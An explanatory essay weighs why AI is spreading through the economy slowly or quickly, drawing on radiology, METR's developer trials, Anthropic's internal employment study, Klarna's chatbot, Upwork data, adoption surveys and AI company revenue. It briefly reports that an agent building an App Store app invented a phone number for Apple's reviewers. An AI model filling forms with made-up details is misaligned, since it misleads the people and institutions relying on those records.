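Permissions are a larger problem for agents than for chatbots. Forward Future's *Why don't people care about AI agents yet* points out that a chatbot requires little more than a browser, while an agent's user has to connect accounts, grant access and supervise the results. In an experiment published in April 2026 by 17 researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, an agent forgot where it had stored the correct login details for its task. A more capable agent would make fewer such mistakes but could do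 more damage with a company's bank login, so it doesn't become easier for the owner to decide whether to grant access.

Licensing rules apply no matter how good the AI's work is. American states forbid non-lawyers from practising law, and a company whose AI breaks this rule can face steep fines and criminal liability. States define the practice of law so vaguely that a company may not know in advance whether an answer counts as legal advice. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument in a February 2026 essay with Justin Curl, a Harvard law student.

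Regulators also respond to failures by limiting what AI may do. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. New rules followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading, even for programs that work well.

Technology can produce work faster than the people in charge can deal with it, as happened in state courts. Once debt collectors could cheaply buy debts and file lawsuits, their cases overwhelmed the courts. Some courts delegated the cases to assistants, and others ran courtrooms without a judge. A manager whose AI drafts 50 contracts a day faces a similar choice between letting them pile up and signing them without reading them carefully.

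People whose work is at stake can get a reform reversed. Utah and Arizona loosened their rules on who may own a law firm, and Utah also let some firms apply for exemptions from the ban on non-lawyers practising law. Utah's regulator received only 20 complaints, but lawyers and business groups petitioned both states' supreme courts to restrict the schemes. Utah's court raised its entry requirements, and the number of authorised providers fell from 39 to 11 between 2022 and 2025. Arizona's court kept its scheme, and the number there rose from 19 to 136. These figures include providers that don't use AI.

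Human newcomers face several of the same obstacles, but firms have routines for dealing with them. A new accountant has a licence and references, and the firm's insurance already covers staff like her. Nobody has built equivalent arrangements for AI accountants. If a regulator and an insurer did so for one model, every firm could use them. Obstacles that better AI can't remove could therefore still disappear quickly once someone with authority decides to remove them.

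### Radiology

Radiology seems ideal for AI because radiologists read digital images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years.

AI is now common in radiology. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared over 700 AI models for the field, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. A few medical systems are allowed to work without a doctor reading the image. One of them, IDx-DR, checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease.

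Hospitals nevertheless want more radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The average radiologist earned $571,000 that year, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models and employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction, according to the magazine Prospect.

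Rising demand is part of the reason hospitals still need more radiologists even as AI speeds up their work. Americans are ageing and cancer rates are rising, so patients need more scans than the existing radiologists can read, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026). Suppose reading images takes half of a radiologist's time and AI cuts that time by 20%. Each radiologist can then handle about 11% more patients. If the number of patients rises by 30%, the hospital still needs about 17% more radiologists.

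Regulation has let AI tools into hospitals. At the end of 2025, the FDA's list of AI devices across all of medicine had 1,430 entries, and 1,376 of them came through its streamlined process, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The manufacturer has to show that its device is similar to one already on the market, which is easier for another tool that helps radiologists than for the first system meant to replace them. Regulation therefore probably explains some of the emphasis on assisting radiologists.

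Liability is another obstacle. If a hospital let AI read scans alone, someone other than a radiologist would have to be liable for a missed tumour. Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability among the safeguards that stop doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. Such safeguards can explain why a radiologist still looks at most scans, but not why hospitals want more radiologists than before.

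Radiologists also advise on which scan to order, discuss results with surgeons and guide needles during biopsies. Narayanan doesn't attribute the profession's growth to any known skill at which radiologists outperform AI, and he suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

Patel could reply that hospitals have never had an AI radiologist. A model that finds one kind of abnormality is useful, but a radiologist is supposed to notice whatever is wrong, including things the referring doctor didn't ask about. A department with 250 separate models is still far from having an AI that can do a radiologist's job. The radiologist Andrew Moriarity told Issue Number One that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as ordinary cars, and that healthcare AI is "much closer to 2010" than to 2026.

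Radiology is therefore strong evidence against forecasts, like Hinton's, that assume AI will replace workers once it masters one of their skills. It is weaker evidence that hospitals would take decades to use an AI that could do everything a radiologist does at a screen.

### Well-run firms adopt AI sooner

Firms within one country vary widely in how ready they are for AI. *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026) describes research at Cambridge's Bennett School, with Diane Coyle and Rebecca Riley, on whether management explains some of this variation. The researchers used an official British survey that asks firms how they respond to problems, track performance, set targets, and hire and promote people. They averaged each firm's answers into a management score for 2020 and compared it with the technologies the firm was using in 2023.

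Firms with higher scores were more likely to be using AI, even among firms of similar size, age, industry, location and productivity. Tracking performance and setting clear targets mattered most. The link between scores and cloud computing use was less than half as strong, and there was no clear link with the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment.

Poquiz and Nguyen suggest this is mainly because people have to evaluate what AI produces, and because AI affects several departments at once. An insurer can tell whether an AI is doing well if it already measures how long each claim takes and how often customers appeal. Otherwise, it first has to find out how well its own staff do.

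Poquiz and Nguyen measured management three years before adoption, so AI is unlikely to have caused the good management. But something else could have caused both, such as an ambitious owner or spare cash. They also caution that the technologies are at different stages. Specialised software is old enough for suppliers and other firms to guide a badly run business through adopting it, but AI wasn't in 2023. They don't report how much the adopters gained.

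AI agents were barely in use in 2023, so these results can't show how firms would cope with a drop-in remote worker. Repeating the study could help show whether AI is getting closer to one. If management mattered much less for AI adoption in 2026 than in 2023, firms would probably be finding AI easier to fit into their work. Management would still matter somewhat even with a perfect drop-in worker, since badly run firms also get less out of the people they hire.

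### Can AI do the integration work?

Narayanan and Kapoor's obstacles would matter less if AI could remove them itself. Researchers tested this on a small scale in the April 2026 experiment with the forgotten login details, when they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and take the app through review.

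It succeeded, but it lost track of the login details and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. One of these errors required a person to step in. The project cost about $1,000, of which building and submitting the app accounted for only $25. Most of the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied, which the researchers think a better set-up could do for far less.

Agents can therefore already handle some bureaucracy cheaply. But Apple publishes its requirements and has a strong incentive to accept good apps, whereas an agent inside an insurer might have to find out which of two departments owns a database and persuade both to share it. An invented phone number on a form that a company is legally responsible for could also have serious consequences.

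AI companies are sending engineers to do the integration for customers, such as the "forward deployed" engineers OpenAI sends to John Deere. These engineers can shorten the delay for large customers, and Narayanan and Kapoor see their use as a sign that AI companies have started to take adoption seriously. The need for them also suggests that AI can't yet do this work alone. If a company had 1,000 such engineers and each project took four of them six months, it could serve 500 customers a year. That would cover many of the largest firms but very few bookkeeping offices.

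### Can new firms replace slow ones?

An economy can also change without its old firms adapting, if new firms take their customers. *The Diffusion Gap* (2026), a blog post about a podcast conversation with Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, describes start-ups that can automate a marketing team with one person and Claude Code. It says big companies are much more than a year away from doing the same. The post treats this as a reason AI will reach large companies late, but it could equally be a reason some of them will lose business to the leaner rivals Byrnes expects.

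Even a very successful newcomer needs time to grow. An insurer that starts with 0.1% of the market and doubles its share every year takes nine years to pass 50%. If its share grows by 50% a year, it takes more than 15. Thousands of newcomers growing at once would take over the market faster, and a bookkeeping start-up made up mostly of AI could expand without recruiting. But a new insurer also needs a licence and enough capital to pay claims.

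Newcomers sometimes get past regulation by ignoring it. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their essay with Curl that Uber and Airbnb succeeded partly by accepting fines and growing so quickly that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise their services. Neither had to wait for taxi firms or hotels to reorganise. The same tactic would be much riskier for a company whose AI read scans without permission, because a missed tumour does more harm than an unlicensed taxi ride.

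Competition can slow adoption as well as speed it up. A firm that falls behind its rivals has a reason to hurry, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that careless uses of AI have badly hurt several companies, so firms that care about their reputation have a reason to go slowly. A bank whose faulty AI agent loses customers' money could lose more business than a bank that waits a year to use one.

Competition can also speed up adoption without lowering prices. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI, each can produce more documents and arguments, and each has to answer more from the other. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Law firms could adopt AI within a few years while their clients pay as much as before to resolve a dispute and wait longer for a judge to hear it.

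## What happened in software, customer service and freelance work

AI has so far changed software development more than freelance work. At Anthropic, AI agents now put in several times as many hours as the staff, while freelance contracts in the work most exposed to AI have fallen by only about a tenth compared with unexposed work. If reorganisation were the main obstacle to AI, freelance work would have changed most by now and software development least. A client can replace a freelancer with AI without reorganising anything, whereas replacing customer-service agents takes some reorganisation and replacing software developers who work in a team takes more.

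### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, paying them $150 an hour. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, split so that each would take an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

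Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. The blogger Dubach (2026) notes that they believed AI had made them 20% faster. This mistake matters beyond programming because many firms judge AI by asking their staff how much time it saves.

The developers already knew their projects, but the AI started each task without that knowledge. This fits Patel's view that AI is held back because it can't learn a job, but a trial of 16 people can't show which of several possible causes mattered most.

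The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown is now history. In August 2025, METR began another trial with 10 of the same developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives the results of both trials:

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
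| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The late-2025 confidence intervals, which give the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, both include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

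Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. Across all ten, AI reduces 56 hours of work to about 19, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks to the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found an average speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so they had some idea of where AI would help. The developer who gained most was only 25% faster. But some participants ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure.

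### One engineer and 800,000 lines of code

In 2026 some engineers gave AI whole projects. GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of the programming language Rust. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), the work took about three and a half months and cost about $120,000 in AI use. One engineer led most of it with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

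If the old approach had needed five engineers for 18 months, at $200,000 a year each, it would have cost $1.5 million. The AI bill and one engineer's pay for three and a half months come to about $180,000, not counting the time of the team that helped.

A rewrite suits AI unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. An agent can run both, compare the results and fix the differences without asking anyone what the customer wants, whereas most programming starts from a vaguer request. Cheap rewrites could still remove one obstacle to AI elsewhere. For example, an insurer with claims software from the 1990s might now be able to afford a replacement, though its staff would still have to check that the new system paid the right claims.

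### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed account of agents at work is *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), in which Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues studied their own employer, a company that sells agents. They used hiring records, usage logs, calendars, surveys and 17 long interviews with staff, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

By August 2026, employee-directed agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, not counting agents that ran entirely by themselves. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, though, because the agent may spend it on a dead end or on something no one would have paid a person to do.

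*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that software engineers submitted about five times as many code changes as they had six months earlier. The study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the adopters later added much more code, and colleagues deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human code. But the engineers chose when to adopt, so those who expected to benefit most may have adopted first.

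More code doesn't mean proportionally more useful software. The State of AI reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and in a securities filing the company put the share for September above 90%. When Anthropic polled 130 employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks that estimate is probably too high, according to Live in the Future, and METR's first trial is a good reason to agree.

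People can't keep up with the agents. About 80% of the time that passed in Claude sessions went on waiting for a person to respond. If a session lasts 100 minutes and the agent works for 20 of them, a model twice as fast shortens the session only to 90 minutes. The software engineer Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists how long a person would need to read everything their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute:

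| Department | Hours of reading for one week of agents' output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

Checking the work by reading it would take more than ten full-time readers per engineer, so engineers have to rely on other checks. Some have one agent review another's work. The share of employees' Claude sessions used to manage agents rose from 10% to 22%. Employees also spend more time in meetings than they did a year ago.

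An idle agent costs little, and Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The agents' own limits also contribute to the shortage of human attention. One engineer complained that they ask for trivial help as urgently as they report a serious problem, whereas a good human colleague knows when to interrupt. A better AI would need less attention, so Patel could count much of this bottleneck as an ability that AI still lacks.

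At Anthropic, too, junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently. In an April survey, about a third of the managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

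Anthropic may have more junior staff than before, even though their share has fallen. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that the company tripled in size and still hires more technical people than before. If its technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors doubled, from 21 to 42 for every 100 technical staff it started with.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. The newspaper noted that Anthropic could soon list on the stock market. Anthropic also sells agents, so it benefits from reports of how much they do. But the study also found that Anthropic's own staff can't keep up with the agents, which is less obviously good publicity.

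Agents have taken over much of the coding at Anthropic without taking over developers' jobs. Wilmers and his co-authors write that the company has "thoroughly molded its workflows around AI". An insurer that buys the same agents but keeps its existing workflows can't expect the same results.

### If AI companies automate their own research

Slow adoption by insurers and hospitals would matter less if AI companies could use AI to improve AI. These companies develop the models, decide what permissions to give them and employ people who are keen to use them. If AI speeds up their research, they get better models sooner, and those models speed up the research further. Earlier models could help to invent one that learns on the job, and an insurer that had ignored AI for years could then adopt it.

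In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work.

The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and AI judges can rate work too highly, as one did on the Remote Labor Index. The rise since February is more convincing than the exact level, provided the models didn't start giving higher ratings for the same work over those six months.

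Even if the 26% figure is right, Claude's share of the work can't yet make the research much faster. If that share took people no time and everything else took as long as before, each researcher could do about 1.35 times as much. Supervision makes the gain smaller, but AI also helps with research that people lead, which the 26% leaves out.

Computing power may be a tighter limit than researchers' time. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month and its researchers already have 300 ideas worth testing. An AI that proposes another 3,000 won't increase the number of experiments, so it helps only if its ideas are better or its experiments need less computing power. More chips cost money, and much of that money has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers, so very slow adoption of AI elsewhere could slow the research.

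Automated AI research is a bigger problem for Patel's dates than for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Patel expects it to take years to develop AI that can learn on the job, and automated research could shorten that. It couldn't give an AI a medical licence or make a hospital share its records, although a much more capable AI would give the hospital a stronger reason to share them.

### Customer service: help for the newest agents

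Customer service should be easier to automate than software development, because firms have already written down much of what their agents should say. An early study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

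The least experienced and least skilled agents improved most in both speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but their work quality fell slightly. The AI seems to have given newcomers some of what experienced agents already knew, so the firm would have less reason to pay for experience.

If each customer service agent handles 15% more problems, a firm needs about 13% fewer agents to handle the same number. That is a useful saving, but the agents still held the conversations and decided which of the AI's suggestions to use.

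### Klarna's customer-service chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further and had AI talk to customers directly. In February 2024 it said a chatbot it had built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 agents (Fortune, 2024). The chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

That works out to roughly 150 conversations per agent per working day, or one every three minutes. Human agents can handle several chats at once, but at this rate many of the conversations were probably short and simple. The AI's share of the total work was therefore probably smaller than its share of the chats.

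Klarna could use the chatbot quickly partly because it had already outsourced customer service, so it could buy fewer hours from its contractors without dismissing its own staff. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, separately hoped to shrink its own workforce to 2,000 people, from a peak of 5,000.

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that this had led to "lower quality". Three months earlier, he had told Bloomberg that AI could already do every human job, according to Fortune (2025). Klarna began to recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the recruits would work from home and log in when needed, much as Uber drivers do, and that Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents Klarna still used.

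Klarna kept the chatbot and continued not to replace most employees who left, though critics of AI often cite its case as a retreat. *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company was still using a mixture of AI and human agents in June 2026. According to Sacra, Klarna said by early 2026 that its AI did the work of more than 850 full-time agents.

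The increase from 700 to 850 was only about 21% over two years in which AI models improved enormously. Klarna's chatbot replaced people almost at once on the easy questions and then made much slower progress on the rest. Limits in the AI's abilities and outside obstacles could both explain the slowdown. Siemiatkowski's remark about quality suggests that the AI couldn't handle some conversations well enough. But he also said that Klarna's brand depended on customers knowing they could reach a person, and a better chatbot wouldn't necessarily change that.

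### Contractors before employees

Other firms have also found it easier to cut outside workers than their own employees. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 American businesses that use Claude. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the firms were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the firm had eliminated the position. Nine had cut outsourcing, including software development, customer service and legal work, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026).

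Offshore contractors were among the first to lose work, according to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026). Earlier offshoring may have made them easier to replace, since an AI can now follow the rules that firms wrote for workers abroad.

One company interviewed introduced an agent to check documents against the company's approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Yet interviewees said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. All the firms were Anthropic customers, and the researchers chose them for variety, so the proportions can't be applied to American business as a whole.

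### Freelancers on Upwork

Freelancers should be the first to lose work to a drop-in remote worker. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out that a company can let a freelance contract expire without severance pay or a formal process, and that most freelance work consists of well-defined tasks. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for freelance writing and coding jobs had fallen 21% relative to posts for jobs that depend on manual skills.

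Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed freelancers for much longer. They collected the records of 49,610 people who had won at least one contract on Upwork in 2022, covering 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each person's line of work for exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

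Siddiq and Zhang then compared how demand changed in more and less exposed work after ChatGPT's release. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected all freelancers equally, such as a weak economy. They found that contracts in the most exposed work fell by about 7% relative to unexposed work. Over the last four quarters of the study, the gap was 9.6%.

The loss was therefore still growing more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, but it was far from a collapse. The figure could understate the loss because the data exclude people who had closed their accounts by March 2026. It could also overstate the fall in total demand, because the data exclude anyone who joined after 2022 and some contracts may have gone to those newcomers. A study of 312,143 freelancers on a large platform, described by Knowledge at Wharton, found that many new freelancers arrived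 after ChatGPT's release while total earnings and contracts held steady.

AI also changed which freelancers clients chose. In exposed work, a freelancer's education, experience and reputation became less useful for predicting who would win contracts, and price more useful. Over the last four quarters, the advantage of freelancers with strong profiles shrank by about 10% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients expect AI to make everyone's work more alike. That fits the customer-service study, in which the weakest agents gained most.

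Freelancers who use AI can lose income even when clients still hire people. If a translation that took ten hours now takes four, a client who knows this may offer to pay for only four. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market.

### What clients still pay people to do

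OpenAI and Upwork compared the work people do in ChatGPT with the work clients post on Upwork. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's own categories. Some of the clearest contrasts are:

| Kind of work | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in Upwork share from a year earlier (percentage points) |
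|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | −0.57 |
| Data entry and transcription | 0.4% | 1.1% | −0.30 |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | 0.9% | 3.8% | −0.16 |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | +1.38 |
| Mobile app development | 0.2% | 7.8% | +2.27 |

Content writing lost almost a third of its share of Upwork posts in a year, while bookkeeping lost only about 4% of its share. If people were using ChatGPT instead of freelancers, one would expect work that was relatively common in ChatGPT use to lose share on Upwork, and work that was relatively rare in ChatGPT use to gain it. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 followed this pattern. Data entry was one of the 20 that didn't. It is rare in ChatGPT use but still lost share, perhaps because clients automate it with other software.

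These are shares, so a gain doesn't necessarily mean more work. If total posts fell from 100 to 80 and video rose from 10% to 12% of them, the number of video posts would fall from 10 to 9.6. The comparison also leaves out other AI products, including the agents that many programmers use. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers can prosper together.

When a shop owner writes product descriptions with a chatbot instead of hiring a freelancer, the owner does part of the freelancer's job and the AI does the rest. As in this example, the AI that replaces a content writer is usually not a drop-in remote worker.

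Clients have also started to ask for different projects. Posts that involved AI had budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same line of work and month. Clients offered hourly rates only 1.5% higher for this work, but when they hired by the hour they bought about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. They also more often combined tasks that had rarely appeared together, such as making AI-generated video and editing it with motion graphics. Some of this extra work may exist only because AI made ambitious projects affordable. People are therefore redesigning work around AI even in a market where the client has no office to reorganise.

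AI replaced freelancers early in writing, where it was already good, but it hasn't replaced them in most other freelance work. Cautious managers and old office routines can't explain much of that, so AI's missing abilities are a better explanation. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, when the best AI could complete only about 4% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. The index includes video and animation, which gained share on Upwork. By November the best score was 41.3%. If AI can now do that much of the work and freelancers' contracts hold up through 2027, missing abilities will become a much weaker explanation.

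## How fast AI is spreading through the economy

Software teams, call centres and freelancers make up a small part of the economy. Across the whole economy, about half of American employees use AI at work, a quarter of businesses use it, and AI plays a part in perhaps 6% of working hours. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. An insurer that paid a large bill for AI for all 5,000 of its staff would count as an adopter even if most of them opened it twice a year and the company processed claims exactly as before.

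### Who has used AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% of establishments had used it, and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The current share is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

Graphs of this survey can mislead because its question changed. Until November 2025 it asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bookkeeping office that used AI only to draft emails could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the new wording, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026 (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20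 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The share has therefore grown by between a quarter and a half in a year.

The survey also gives a three-person office the same weight as an insurer's headquarters. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

Gallup surveys employees rather than businesses. In August 2026, 53% said they used AI in their job at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. This is a much looser measure than use in the last two weeks, and it can include employees who use AI without their employer's involvement. North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) describes a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer questions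 about supplies he doesn't know well. A manager filling in the Census form might not know about this kind of use.

### How much people use it

Gallup also asks how often people use AI. Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*, and Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, give the earlier results:

| Share of US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
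| At least a few times a year | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

The share who use AI only occasionally, which is the first row minus the second, has barely changed, from 22% to 21%, so the growth has been in regular use. Even in technology, where daily use is most common, it is only 44%. It is 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and no more than 17% in any other industry.

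Hours of use are a better measure of depth, but few surveys measure them. From their survey of American adults, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that workers used generative AI in 4.1% of all working hours in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the same 5.7% for the end of 2025, but describes it as a share of tasks.

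In a 40-hour week, 5.7% is about two and a quarter hours, averaged over everyone with a job. If the share of work hours spent using AI has since grown at the same rate as daily use in Gallup's surveys, it would have reached about 9% by August 2026. This is a rough guess, because Gallup counts both a programmer who runs agents all day and an office manager who asks one question each morning as daily users.

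Hours of AI use are also becoming harder to interpret. At Anthropic, agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. If an employee spends ten minutes giving an agent a day's work, their AI use could be counted as ten minutes or a day.

### The comparison with computers and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming found that people took up generative AI faster than they took up PCs or the internet. By August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had adopted generative AI. The equivalent figure was about 20% for PCs three years after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and about 30% for the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic.

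Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how much people use the technology and what it costs them. Few people bought the first IBM PC, which cost more than $1,500, just to try it once. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. They argue that, measured by hours of use, generative AI might have spread more slowly than the PC did.

The early adoption figures reveal little about how heavily people use AI. When Bick, Blandin and Deming first published their comparison of AI with the personal computer in 2024, they estimated that workers used AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. But AI's low cost is a real advantage. An insurer in 1984 had to buy a machine for each employee before it could find out whether computers helped, whereas an insurer today can find out whether AI helps in an afternoon. The comparison therefore shows that the cost of getting started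 has almost disappeared as an obstacle to adoption, but not how quickly firms will overcome the other obstacles.

### What customers pay

Spending is harder to dismiss as casual use, since businesses mostly pay AI companies according to how much they use. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The two companies' combined revenue was $27 billion for the quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate.

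AI companies usually quote a higher number called the run rate. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). An extra $100 million in usage fees in those 28 days adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, even if it never recurs. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Wall Street Journal sources quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Together they total about $131 billion, though the two companies may not calculate their run rates the same way (Fortune, 2026).

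Much of the growth comes from large customers. The number paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to about 11,900 in twelve months. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so usage rose faster than revenue.

Revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI is slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and the company warns that its run rate will grow more slowly from here, possibly much more slowly. OpenAI's run rate barely changed in October and November, even though it released new models in mid-November.

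### Testing Patel's revenue claim

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel put AI companies' revenue at about one ten-thousandth of what knowledge workers earn. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, that revenue would be about $3 billion.

AI companies were already earning far more than that when he wrote. Anthropic's run rate alone was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Willison (2026), and OpenAI's was about $20 billion. For the two companies' $29 billion to be one ten-thousandth of knowledge workers' pay, that pay would have to be $290 trillion, more than twice the output of the whole world. The true gap was a factor of about 1,000, and it has since narrowed:

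| Knowledge workers' yearly pay, if it is | AI revenue as a share of it, end of 2025 ($29 billion) | AI revenue as a share of it, autumn 2026 ($131 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion | 1/690 | 1/150 |
| $30 trillion | 1/1,030 | 1/230 |
| $50 trillion | 1/1,720 | 1/380 |

Whichever row is most accurate, the gap shrank by a factor of about 4.5 in less than a year. The totals leave out Google and every other AI developer, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.

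Patel's point still holds after the correction. Customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic less than 1% of what they pay knowledge workers, which would be strange if AI could do most of those workers' jobs at anything like their wages. But AI is much cheaper than people. If AI cost a tenth of the wage for the same work, $131 billion would pay for work that costs $1.3 trillion in wages, or about 4% of a $30 trillion wage bill. Much of the revenue doesn't replace anyone's work, so the 4% illustrates how much price matters and doesn't estimate how much work AI has taken over.

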